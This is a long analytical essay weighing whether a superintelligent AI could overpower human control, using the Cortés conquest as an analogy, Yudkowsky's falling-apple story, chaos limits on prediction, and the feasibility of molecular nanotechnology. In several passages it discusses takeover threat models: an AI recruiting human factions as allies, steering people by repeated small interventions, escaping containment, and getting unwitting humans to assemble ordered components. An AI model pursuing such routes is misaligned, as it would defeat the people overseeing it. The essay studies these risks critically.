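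The Mexica could have foreseen an alliance among their enemies, because they had come to power through one. In the early 1400s, according to an article from the reference publisher EBSCO, they joined the cities of Texcoco and Tlacopán in a revolt against Azcapotzalco, then the strongest city in the valley. Spanish chroniclers report that Moctezuma feared such an uprising if he attacked Cortés, but he had no good way to counter the danger. He could not win quickly in open country, and Townsend argues that a slow, bloody victory near the capital would have ruined him politically, because his subjects put up with Mexica rule in return for peace. He later offered a year's tax relief to towns that stayed loyal, but the Spaniards were burning towns that received his messengers.

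The Mexica also had leverage from the value of their help, which is *g* in the formula. The Spaniards in Tenochtitlan relied on them for food, and when the city stopped supplying it, the horses ate the straw mats off the floors. The Mexica lost this leverage once the Spaniards reached Tlaxcala and could get food there.

### Disease, weapons, allies and intelligence

Historians disagree about how much the epidemic mattered. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much credit for the fall of the capital as Spanish arms and strategy. Townsend does not think it was decisive, because it also killed the Spaniards' allies. After readers objected that he had underrated disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. He also points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. Europeans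 could therefore seize ports without an epidemic, but taking a port is a much smaller task than conquering an empire.

The contributions of weapons and allies are hard to separate, because the Spaniards needed allies to win and relied on their weapons and ships to keep them. Kokotajlo estimates that allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Townsend agrees that without them the Spaniards would eventually have starved or fallen to greater numbers, but argues that Spanish technology kept the allies loyal. After the Mexica captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards during the siege, many allied warriors went home. The usual explanation is that they rejoined the Spaniards because Mexica priests had promised a great victory within eight days and it had not come. In Cortés's letter, however, they come back immediately after a ship has brought more powder and crossbows.

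Kokotajlo and Townsend disagree about how large the technological lead was. Kokotajlo calls Spanish technology better "but not that much better". He says in his talk that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. Townsend describes a huge divide. Spanish crossbows and guns pierced cotton armour from a distance, and three horses could turn a dire situation into a rout of the enemy. The first Spanish death, which Cortés mourned, came several weeks into the campaign after the expulsion. Terrain explains part of the difference, because the Spaniards were nearly invincible on open ground but died in large numbers on causeways and in gorges. At least twice, ambushes in narrow passages killed more than forty of them.

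As far as anyone can tell, superior intelligence explains none of this. Drawing on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Townsend traces the technological gap to farming. People in the Middle East's Fertile Crescent had protein-rich wild plants, such as wheat and peas, that were worth settling down to grow. People in Mexico needed thousands of years to breed maize from a nearly useless wild grass, so they settled later and had less time to accumulate inventions.

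Kokotajlo thinks that strategy and diplomacy mattered. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, and doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the difference to experience, since the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro had the example of Cortés. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a set of forecasts about what the histories would show, he was 80% confident that he would find the Aztecs had a worse sense of Spanish technology and tactics than the Spaniards had of the Aztecs', but only 65% confident that he would find the Aztecs had a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning.

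To apply this to AI, Kokotajlo adds that "perhaps" greater intelligence would bring the same benefits as greater experience. The conquest supports this indirectly at most, because both sides had human minds. If people could conquer others who were just as clever, a cleverer agent might do so too, provided it had an advantage comparable to the Spaniards' ships, horses and steel. He thinks better software could be enough, for instance in piloting drones, aiming missile defences, hacking and producing propaganda. If it isn't, the AI would first have to invent and build its advantage, and premise 4 assumes that it could.

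### Near defeat, and the expeditions that failed

Townsend accepts that the Spaniards came close to disaster more than once, but also that the Aztecs were bound to fall, if not to Cortés then to another expedition soon after him. These claims are compatible because Spain could keep trying. Cortés survived his worst defeat because the Tlaxcalans took him in and ships kept arriving. A contained AI that failed as badly might have nowhere to recover and no chance to try again.

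An AI could try to get a refuge as Cortés did, by finding allies. Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror persuades people to obey, wins a battle with their help and uses the victory to attract more followers. An AI might start by advising one human faction against its rivals. The AI would need people's help, but this would give them leverage only if they withheld it together. Each town around Tenochtitlan, however, had reason to join Cortés to avoid being burned, whatever its neighbours did.

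Writers disagree about what the allies gained. Kokotajlo says the Spanish later broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, another essay that uses the analogy, says the allies gained substantial long-term benefits. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk notes that the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status after the conquest. The Tlaxcalans did better than the Mexica but still became subjects of Spain.

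People remember Cortés because he won, and anyone who looks only at famous conquests will overestimate how often small forces succeed. Narváez, by contrast, had more men than Cortés in 1520 but lost them to him. In 1528 he led about 300 men into Florida with the same kinds of weapons and horses as Cortés, and only four of them reached Mexico. When asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar.

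Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three conquerors from one small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that he found Afonso only after predicting a third example. But a search for another success will usually turn one up, and it doesn't show how many attempts failed. A better test would be to list every expedition of the period before looking at the results. His stronger reply is that the Aztec and Inca empires, which both fell, were the two largest in the Americas.

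History's warnings about catastrophe have the same problem. In his Guardian piece *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares on how often people have ignored catastrophic risks, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. He answers that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, from Malthus's population collapse to the Y2K computer bug. He adds that a person can be wrong about doom many times and still be right in the end.

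Whether the conquests look typical depends on whether one counts expeditions or empires. Suppose, for illustration, that each expedition against an empire has an independent one in three chance of success. Most expeditions then fail, but an empire that faces five of them has only a 13% chance of surviving them all, since (2/3)⁵ is about 0.13. Defenders can improve their odds by learning between attacks. In Peru, the rebel emperor Manco Inca wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he never retook his capital. For a single AI that humans can reliably switch off after one failed attempt, the success rate per expedition is the better guide. The survival rate of empires matters more if many systems might try, or if one system has copies that humans can't find.

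## The falling apple and the pinball table: what can be worked out from little data

An AI with only one attempt has to get its plan right before it acts, perhaps from very little evidence. Two thought experiments give opposite impressions of how much it could work out in advance. In one, a good enough reasoner gets most of the way to modern physics from a few frames of video of a falling apple. In the other, no reasoner can predict where a pinball will be after a dozen bounces.

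### A message in the stars

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People record the changes as ones and zeros, and after a month and a half they have about four million. These form a picture, a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. When a second picture arrives ten years later, it fits the theory that the grids show objects in a space with five dimensions. The third shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

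The senders are slow, rather dim beings, and the humans conclude that their universe is a simulation on the senders' computer. The humans persuade the senders to give them internet access and then read the senders' physics papers. They trick one of the senders into mixing the contents of some vials, which assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

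The humans stand in for the superintelligence, and most of their advantage is the extra time they get from thinking about sixty billion times faster than their captors. They also have an open channel, a library of other people's experiments and a helper who can do physical work for them. The story illustrates what a very fast mind might do with all these things, but gives little evidence of what it could do without them.

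Yudkowsky writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not the one it thought most likely. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could also see how a blade of grass bends. A Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability and adjusts the probabilities as evidence arrives. In the ideal version, Solomonoff induction, the reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives higher starting probabilities to those with shorter programs. Nobody can build such a reasoner, because it would need unlimited computing power.

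Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can infer. One bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, can on average rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Repeated information adds nothing, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. He argues that these limits lie far above anything humans achieve.

He is right that the amount of data is no obstacle. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains over seven million bits, and a few thousand might be enough to write down the equations of general relativity. It is harder to establish whether any of those bits would differ if general relativity were false.

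### Raising a hypothesis and confirming it

Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Arrogance* that most of the evidence needed for good reason to believe a theory is already needed to think of it. Picking the right hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, because halving 100 million 27 times leaves roughly one. A test that wrongly passes one candidate in a million would leave about a hundred wrong ones. Yudkowsky therefore reasons that when Einstein first wrote down the right equations, he probably had enough evidence to be nearly certain of them. Yet Einstein had almost no experimental data, as Yudkowsky remarks in *Einstein's Speed*.

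Commenters on *Einstein's Arrogance* object that people also make lucky guesses. Most theorists believe their theories and are wrong, and for every physicist who bet on the right branch of mathematics, dozens may have bet on another. People remember Einstein because he was right, as they remember Cortés because he won. Einstein also started with far more than a few pictures. He had Newton's theory, which astronomers had tested for two centuries, and his own special relativity, which grew out of the study of electricity and light.

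Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is true but nearly trivial for an ideal Solomonoff reasoner, because it already considers every computable theory before seeing any frames. The claim would be substantial for a finite machine, which would have to find general relativity among an enormous number of competing theories, but the story gives no argument that a finite machine could do this.

### What the frames contain

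The fullest reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) by titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after one frame each of the apple and the grass. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker, but titotal has a good reason for the stronger reading. A monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations by chance, so what matters is whether the reasoner could use what it had learned.

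titotal grants that a superintelligence could infer a good deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the points near its centre move further across the picture than those near its edge, and markings vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows that the apple's speed is changing.

*[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a LessWrong post, reprints a milder summary of the story, which claims only that people could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies, constant acceleration, from one or two frames. Even this slightly overstates what one or two frames of a falling apple can show. Two frames give a speed and three give an acceleration, but some constant acceleration fits any three positions, so it takes a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. Soon after that, extra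 frames add very little.

Many theories fit the same frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Masses might attract each other, but that would require an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts heavily against this last theory.

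This argument is weaker than it looks. In Solomonoff induction the penalty depends on the length of a description, and a number with 25 zeros takes fewer than a hundred bits to write down. Newton's theory also may not be simpler than Einstein's. It takes fewer symbols if one assumes flat space, but Einstein's equations are compact for someone who knows the geometry of curved space. The spaceship example even supports Yudkowsky's case, because one of Einstein's starting points was that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration.

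However, the rule that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate is simpler than either theory and predicts the frames just as well. The reasoner would have to measure something this rule gets wrong before preferring Newton's theory or Einstein's.

Suppose each pixel covers one millimetre of the scene and the camera takes 30 frames a second. The table shows roughly how far each effect would move the apple.

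| Effect | Shift in the apple's position | Shift in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Constant acceleration, over three frames | 11 millimetres | 11 |
| Weakening of gravity with height, over a one-metre fall | 50 nanometres | 1/20,000 |
| Pull of a second apple half a metre away, during the same fall | 3 × 10⁻¹² metres | 1/400 million |
| Relativistic correction to the same fall | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres | 1/5 trillion |

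The last row uses the rule of thumb that relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of about *v*²/*c*², where *v* is an object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. An apple that has fallen a distance *h* has *v*² = 2*gh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. After one metre, *v*²/*c*² is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the correction to the distance fallen is smaller than the width of a proton.

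Averaging measurements reduces random error in proportion to the square root of their number, so to make up a factor of about 5 trillion, the camera would need more than 10²⁵ measurements. At 30 a second, this would take over a million times the age of the universe.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that aren't random. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the pull of the second apple, and the two apples may disturb the air in a way that looks like attraction. (titotal's figure for the acceleration due to the second apple's pull is ten times too small, but the correct acceleration is still far too small for a webcam to detect.) Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. To test general relativity, astronomers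 measured how far Mercury's orbit drifts from Newton's prediction, about a hundredth of a degree per century, and, during an eclipse, how much the Sun bends starlight.

Reaching relativity through light instead would be difficult, because a webcam records only three colour channels, too few to reconstruct a spectrum. The grass is no easier to work from, because its shape depends on its density, stiffness and internal structure, which the camera doesn't show.

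titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that used neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the scenes they show.

titotal concedes that no real AI would have so little to go on. A system that has read the physics textbooks doesn't need to rediscover gravity, so the apple is relevant mainly to facts that nobody has measured. If no existing data depend on such a fact, a superintelligence can list the possibilities but cannot tell which is true.

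A superintelligence that cannot tell which of two theories is true can still look for a plan that works under either. Someone catching a falling apple doesn't need to know whether Newton's theory or general relativity is right, because the two predict the same position to about fifteen decimal places, but someone building a satellite navigation system does. Missing data therefore matter most for plans that work only if an unmeasured fact has a particular value, and a design for an unfamiliar machine may depend on many such facts.

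### Twelve bounces

In pinball the reasoner knows all the rules and still cannot predict what will happen. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) reduces the game to a ball that bounces without friction between three round discs. The player has to keep the ball between them as long as possible.

Imagine two possible paths of the ball, parallel and a tiny distance *δ* apart, that lead to the same disc of radius *R*. Because the disc is curved, the ball would strike it at a slightly different angle on each path. If a path passes the centre at a distance *b*, the angle of impact *θ* satisfies *b* = *R* sin *θ*. A difference of *δ* in *b* therefore changes *θ* by *δ*/(*R* cos *θ*), which is at least *δ*/*R*. The ball leaves the disc at the same angle at which it arrives, so the bounce doubles the difference, and the two paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2*δ*/*R*. By the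 time they have crossed the gap *L* to the next disc, the distance between them is at least

(2*L*/*R*) × *δ*

Heninger takes *R* as 2 centimetres and *L* as 5 centimetres, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce and reaches 5^*N* × *δ* after *N* bounces. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, because 5¹² is about 244 million. This is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball heading for the centre of the next disc might miss it.

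If a prediction becomes useless once the error reaches a size *D*, the number of bounces a player can predict is

*N* = log(*D*/*δ*) / log 5

With *D* at 2 centimetres, the ball's path can be predicted for one bounce if the starting error is a millimetre, six if it is a micrometre, and almost twelve if it is the width of an atom. Each thousandfold gain in precision adds about four predictable bounces.

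Quantum mechanics probably allows better than atomic precision for something as heavy as a pinball, although Heninger says this is impossible in principle. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, but the effect is smaller for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, a rough calculation puts the quantum limit at a little over 20 bounces. In practice, predictions would fail sooner, because atoms jostle with heat and a disc cannot be smoother than the atoms in it. But the argument holds even at the quantum limit, because a starting error ten million times smaller than an atom would not double the number of predictable bounces.

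Physicists call systems like this chaotic because small uncertainties in them grow exponentially, even when the rules are simple and deterministic. Weather is the classic case. AI Impacts notes that after about ten days, forecasts from large simulations are worse than guesses based on the local historical climate. It also thinks it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, lasting control over a person. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, although single neurons and small networks can be.

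### Steering instead of predicting

Some people are very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores many points. The ramp returns the ball to the flippers, so it rarely gets among the discs. He takes this as support for his view, since the players succeed by avoiding chaos.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* think that the way professionals play refutes Heninger. One reviewer there quotes the essayist Gwern, who claims that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue. The critics object that Heninger proved a limit on prediction and then drew a conclusion about skill. They are right about this, because the limit of twelve bounces applies to someone who launches the ball and then only watches.

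The same arithmetic shows how much a player gains by intervening. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and place it to within a millimetre, the error would grow to about 5 millimetres by the next disc and the next nudge would bring it back to one. The error would stay below 2 centimetres however long the game lasted. With a nudge only after every second bounce, it would reach 25 millimetres and the ball could escape. If the player could place the ball to within a micrometre, one nudge every six bounces would be enough.

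Speed can therefore make up for precision, as one commenter in the discussion points out. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is so chaotic that it would otherwise disperse within milliseconds, but fast and fairly simple control systems can hold it in place. A pendulum balanced upside down stays upright without any prediction if its base vibrates fast enough.

Someone can also steer an outcome by acting far from the chaotic part of the system. The commenter suggests that a government worried about hurricanes could change taxes and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people build houses on the coast, without having to forecast hurricanes months ahead. A pinball player could also cheat by moving the ball with a magnet, like the chess player who pays off the referees.

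A tiny push can have enormous effects in a chaotic system, but an agent can choose the effect only if it knows where the push will lead. One critic commenting on AI Impacts' essay goes too far in the other direction by arguing that these enormous effects make chaotic systems easy to steer. An agent could change the weather by disturbing the air today, but to cause a particular storm in three weeks, it would need the three-week forecast that chaos rules out.

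Steering by feedback avoids this problem, but the agent must keep observing the system and correct it before the errors grow too large. Another commenter on the essay adds that a controller loses control of a chaotic system once it loses contact with it. The commenter suggests that if a weakly superintelligent system needed constant small interventions to keep a person under its influence, a nature retreat might be enough to clear that person's mind.

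This gives containment an advantage that the locked door in the first section did not have. A system that can send one message a day to one reader gets little feedback, and gets it slowly, while the world drifts away from its predictions between messages. It would have to rely on effects that persist without supervision, such as a belief the reader keeps holding or a program that keeps running.

Steering is also harder when others push back. The same commenter points out that opponents who react faster can cancel a push with much less intelligence than it took to plan, unless the push disables them. They can also make themselves unpredictable by basing decisions on random numbers that the other side can't influence. Humans are unlikely to react faster than a computer, but a simple automatic cut-off could, though only where it is installed.

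### Plans that don't need a forecast

If chaos limits prediction in this way, no superintelligence could predict the weather on a given day next year, the price of a particular share that day, or what a particular person will be thinking. It could still make other kinds of forecast. AI Impacts accepts that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its exact course, just as they know January will be colder than July without knowing the temperature on January 14th.

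Humans also fall some way short of the best possible performance in at least one difficult field, forecasting. In a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, the best amateurs scored 0.25 in the first year, when the others scored 0.37, and 0.07 by the end of the second. The preprint *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites an earlier Tetlock study that had suggested nobody could do much better than newspaper readers at political forecasting, since experts did not, but that study tested forecasts decades ahead rather than months.

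The preprint also draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who describe poker and warfare as uncertain activities in which the best moves still reliably improve the odds. A superintelligence in conflict with humans could probably also raise its chance of winning without knowing how the conflict would go.

The limits on prediction matter most for long plans in which every step has to go right. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working. The plan has only about a 12% chance of success. If the planner can see each failure and retry that step once, the chance rises to about 82%. Chaos therefore does little to stop an AI that can watch and correct its plan. But an AI that humans would switch off at the first visible failure can't retry, so its chance stays at about 12%.

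## Molecular nanotechnology: a technology designed without trial and error

Molecular nanotechnology is the usual example of a decisive technology that a superintelligence might design in advance. It means manufacturing with machines small enough to join molecules in exactly the positions a designer chooses. Ordinary chemistry, by contrast, mixes enormous numbers of molecules and relies on them bumping into each other, which *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares to shaking a bag of Lego bricks.

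The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a route to such machines in 1981 and made the idea famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986). In that book, as GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* explains, he imagined tiny mobile "assemblers" that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he worked out the physics in detail, down to a gear of about 3,500 atoms. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a later design, a factory that might fit on a desktop and turn natural gas into products with every atom in place. Carbon nanotubes and most other things called nanotechnology are much less ambitious, since nobody can program them to build large objects.

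A factory that can build anything can build copies of itself. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, machines like Drexler's could double in number every hour, using sunlight and air. At that rate, one machine would become about 17 million in a day if materials and energy didn't run out.

### From lower bound to illustration

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky described how an AI with little more than an internet connection might obtain this technology. It would design the first components by computation, order them from ordinary commercial suppliers, and pay or persuade someone to assemble them without knowing their purpose. The assembled components would form a crude machine that could build better ones. His story about the message in the stars, published the same year, follows the same outline.

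In 2022 Yudkowsky called a version of this scenario his "lower bound", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and perhaps much better. By 2025 he and Soares were claiming less. They still guess that a superintelligence could work out nanotechnology, but they write that this guess "isn't critical" to their book, and the book's takeover story does not rely on it.

A plan offered as a lower bound has to work. If it does, it proves premise 4, the claim that some option would defeat human leverage and that the AI could find it and carry it out. A plan offered as an illustration only has to show what sort of option people might leave off their lists, which it can do even if it would fail.

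### What living cells prove

The best evidence for molecular machines is that every living thing contains them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of algae, solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Algae contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and string together amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the specified order. So tiny, programmable, self-copying factories are possible.

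Yudkowsky and Soares also think an engineer could do much better than nature, because evolution proceeds by small changes that must each be useful when they appear. For example, one nerve in a giraffe's neck runs from the brain down to the heart and back up to the throat, a detour of about fifteen feet that started as a direct route in fish. They add that proteins hold their folded shape mostly by weak attractions, which they compare to static cling, whereas strong bonds hold a diamond together throughout. This comparison makes proteins sound flimsier than they are, because the chain that folds has strong bonds along its whole length. Many proteins also need to be flexible to work.

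Some of the proposed improvements would also run into physical limits. *grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on self-replicating machines, points out that a microscopic machine couldn't melt its building material as a 3D printer does, because large differences in temperature don't last over such small distances. A machine that needed a rare element would have trouble copying itself in the wild, where algae and bacteria already often run short of iron. These objections rule out particular designs, but an engineer could choose others.

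A calculation of a physical limit can be right long before anyone knows how to reach that limit. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman worked out that a speck of material 1/200 of an inch wide could hold the text of every book ever written, about 10¹⁵ bits. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a successful forecast of miniaturisation, and broadly it was. But more than sixty years later, by their figures, Feynman's density is still about 6,000 times that of a modern memory card. *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that people can calculate how molecular machines will behave but can only guess how long it will take to develop them.

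### Drexler and Smalley, 2001 to 2003

The most prominent critic of Drexler's assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering buckyballs, which are football-shaped carbon molecules. He argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers could never work, for two reasons.

- **Fat fingers.** A chemical reaction depends on all the atoms near the spot where the bond forms, perhaps a dozen of them. Smalley reasoned that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each one. Since the fingers would themselves consist of atoms, there would be no room for them all.
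- **Sticky fingers.** The atom that a finger was carrying would often bond to the finger, which then couldn't let go of it.

Drexler and several colleagues answered that year that they had never proposed such fingers. Their machine would hold a reactive molecule by one end and press the other end against the object it was building. Neighbouring atoms would need no fingers because their own bonds would keep them in place. Ribosomes and enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) already bring molecules together in this controlled way.

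*Chemical & Engineering News* published the last exchange between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes need water, and that life in water has never produced a silicon crystal or a piece of steel. Drexler replied that proteins were only a possible starting point, and that later factories would work without water, moving molecules on something like conveyor belts. Smalley's final technical point was that pushing two molecules together in the right place doesn't ensure that they react in the right way.

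Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because an objection that would also rule out the ribosome must be wrong. The last point was harder to settle, since only experiments could show whether Drexler's dry reactions would work as he intended, and nobody had done them. In the much later essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler calls the controversy over tiny fingers pointless and toxic, and repeats that his method doesn't require picking up single atoms.

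Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent review of molecular manufacturing. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that Drexler's arguments relied on accepted science but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable if it existed, but this "does not tell one how to build it". The council compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket. His analysis was right, but engineers took another 54 years to put anything into orbit, and many rockets exploded during that time.

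### Two carbon atoms and a diamond

In the early 2000s, the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to turn the theory into a factory, as titotal (2023) recounts in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. The group chose diamond and similar materials because these are stiff enough to hold a tool steady. It planned to show that a tool could place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools at once, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. It expected to finish the first three stages by 2023.

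titotal explains one of their papers, which simulates a tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Friction doesn't work at this scale, so the tool has to bond to the pair, press it onto the surface until it bonds there too, and then pull away. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and ripping your hand off.

In the simulation, the pair bonded to the surface easily. But when the tool pulled back, tearing the pair off the diamond took less energy than releasing it from the tool. This was the "sticky fingers" problem Smalley had described, although the design had no fingers. A tool tipped with germanium failed in four runs out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. The tools could also fuse with each other, or pull hydrogen off each other and become useless.

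A later paper by the collaboration reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal finds this hard to believe, but says he doesn't know enough about the method to be sure. Two calculations of one small step gave opposite answers, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping to skip experiments.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced only a few blurry images. To see individual atoms, his team needed a probe with a perfect tip. On silicon they could repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface, but diamond is so hard that they had to move the tip to a piece of metal to repair it, then bring it back. The team then moved to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration faded in the early 2010s without having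 placed any carbon atoms on diamond.

In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet used such probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, 33 years after researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that a factory of Drexler's kind would exist by 2010 at the latest. titotal guesses that one is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all.

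An underfunded project with one experimental team can't show that the technology is impossible, but the trouble it ran into was unexpected. The theorists had studied the bonds in great detail, and the experiment stalled on keeping a probe sharp. A superintelligence could plan for that problem by reading Moriarty's account, but there are no accounts of problems that no one has reached yet.

Yudkowsky responded in the comments that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" and now spoke of "covalently bonded" machines, so that people wouldn't dwell on the lack of a method for building with diamond. Another commenter pointed out that stiffness was much of diamond's appeal, because a stiff machine can do the same thing every time. With softer materials, any step can fail, so the machine needs ways to repair its mistakes, as a cell does.

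### The cost of an exact calculation

To get its first machine right without experiments, an AI would have to calculate how the machine would behave. The equations of quantum mechanics are enough in principle, but titotal says they are far too hard to solve exactly.

The trouble is that electrons affect each other, so the equations have to treat them all together. Suppose a computer divides space into a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. For one electron, it must store 1,000 numbers, one for each place the electron could be. For two electrons, it needs a number for every pair of places, which makes a million. For *N* electrons it needs

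1,000^*N* = 10^(3*N*)

The two carbon atoms in the simulated tool have 12 electrons between them and would require 10³⁶ numbers. Two silicon atoms have 28 electrons and would require 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No improvement in ordinary computers would make much difference, because a machine a thousand times larger could handle only one more electron.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks how densely the electrons fill each region instead of following every combination of positions. Its computing time usually grows with the cube of the number of electrons, while that of a common, more accurate method grows with the fourth power. The table shows the resulting computing times if both methods take one minute for 100 electrons. It counts only the outer electrons, which form the bonds, and assumes about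 three per atom.

| Object | Outer electrons | Cost grows with the cube | Cost grows with the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of about 35 atoms | 100 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Cluster of about 350 atoms | 1,000 | 17 hours | 1 week |
| Drexler's gear, about 3,500 atoms | 10,000 | 2 years | 190 years |
| Ribosome, about 100,000 atoms | 300,000 | 51,000 years | 150 million years |

These times are for a single arrangement of the atoms, and a moving machine passes through a great many. A computer a thousand times faster could handle an object ten times as large by the first method and less than six times as large by the second. Both methods can give wrong answers. The simplest versions of density functional theory are often off by a factor of two when predicting the property that determines whether a crystal conducts electricity.

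However, a designer rarely has to calculate everything so carefully. Chemists often treat only the few dozen atoms around a reaction with quantum mechanics and the rest as balls joined by springs, a combination whose inventors won the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Drexler says ball-and-spring software can easily model the machinery he has in mind. He is probably right about gears and bearings, where no bonds break. But the two simulations of the germanium tool disagreed about the moment when a bond had to break, and the faster methods are least reliable at such moments.

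Designers can also choose things whose behaviour is easy to calculate. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Drexler based his 1992 computer designs on sliding diamond rods because rods were simpler to analyse than electronics. However, diamond turned out to be difficult to work with in the laboratory. Proteins are easier to obtain, since companies make them to order, but for decades nobody could reliably calculate how they would fold.

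### What computation has achieved with proteins

Critics of Yudkowsky's scenario often used to object that predicting how proteins fold was too difficult. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 largely overcame this difficulty. In a blind test, it predicted the shapes of most proteins to within about the width of an atom. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for this work. Yudkowsky said in 2022 that he heard the objection less often.

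AlphaFold predicts protein structures without solving the quantum equations. It uses regularities learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over several decades, and it compares each protein with its natural relatives. Its success shows that an estimate of the computing power needed for exact simulation can be a very poor guide to what is achievable. But this shortcut required a large collection of data, and none like it exists for artificial molecular machines. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI couldn't build one from unrelated experiments, because most of what it needed to learn would be specific to those machines.

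Researchers have since gone from predicting natural proteins to designing new ones, mostly "binders" that stick to a chosen target. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, reported that 10% to 100% of their designs worked when tested, depending on the target, without further rounds of improvement. The company Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that 16% of the antibodies designed by its program Chai-2 bound to their targets. It tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets, in a single round, and found at least one that worked for half of the targets.

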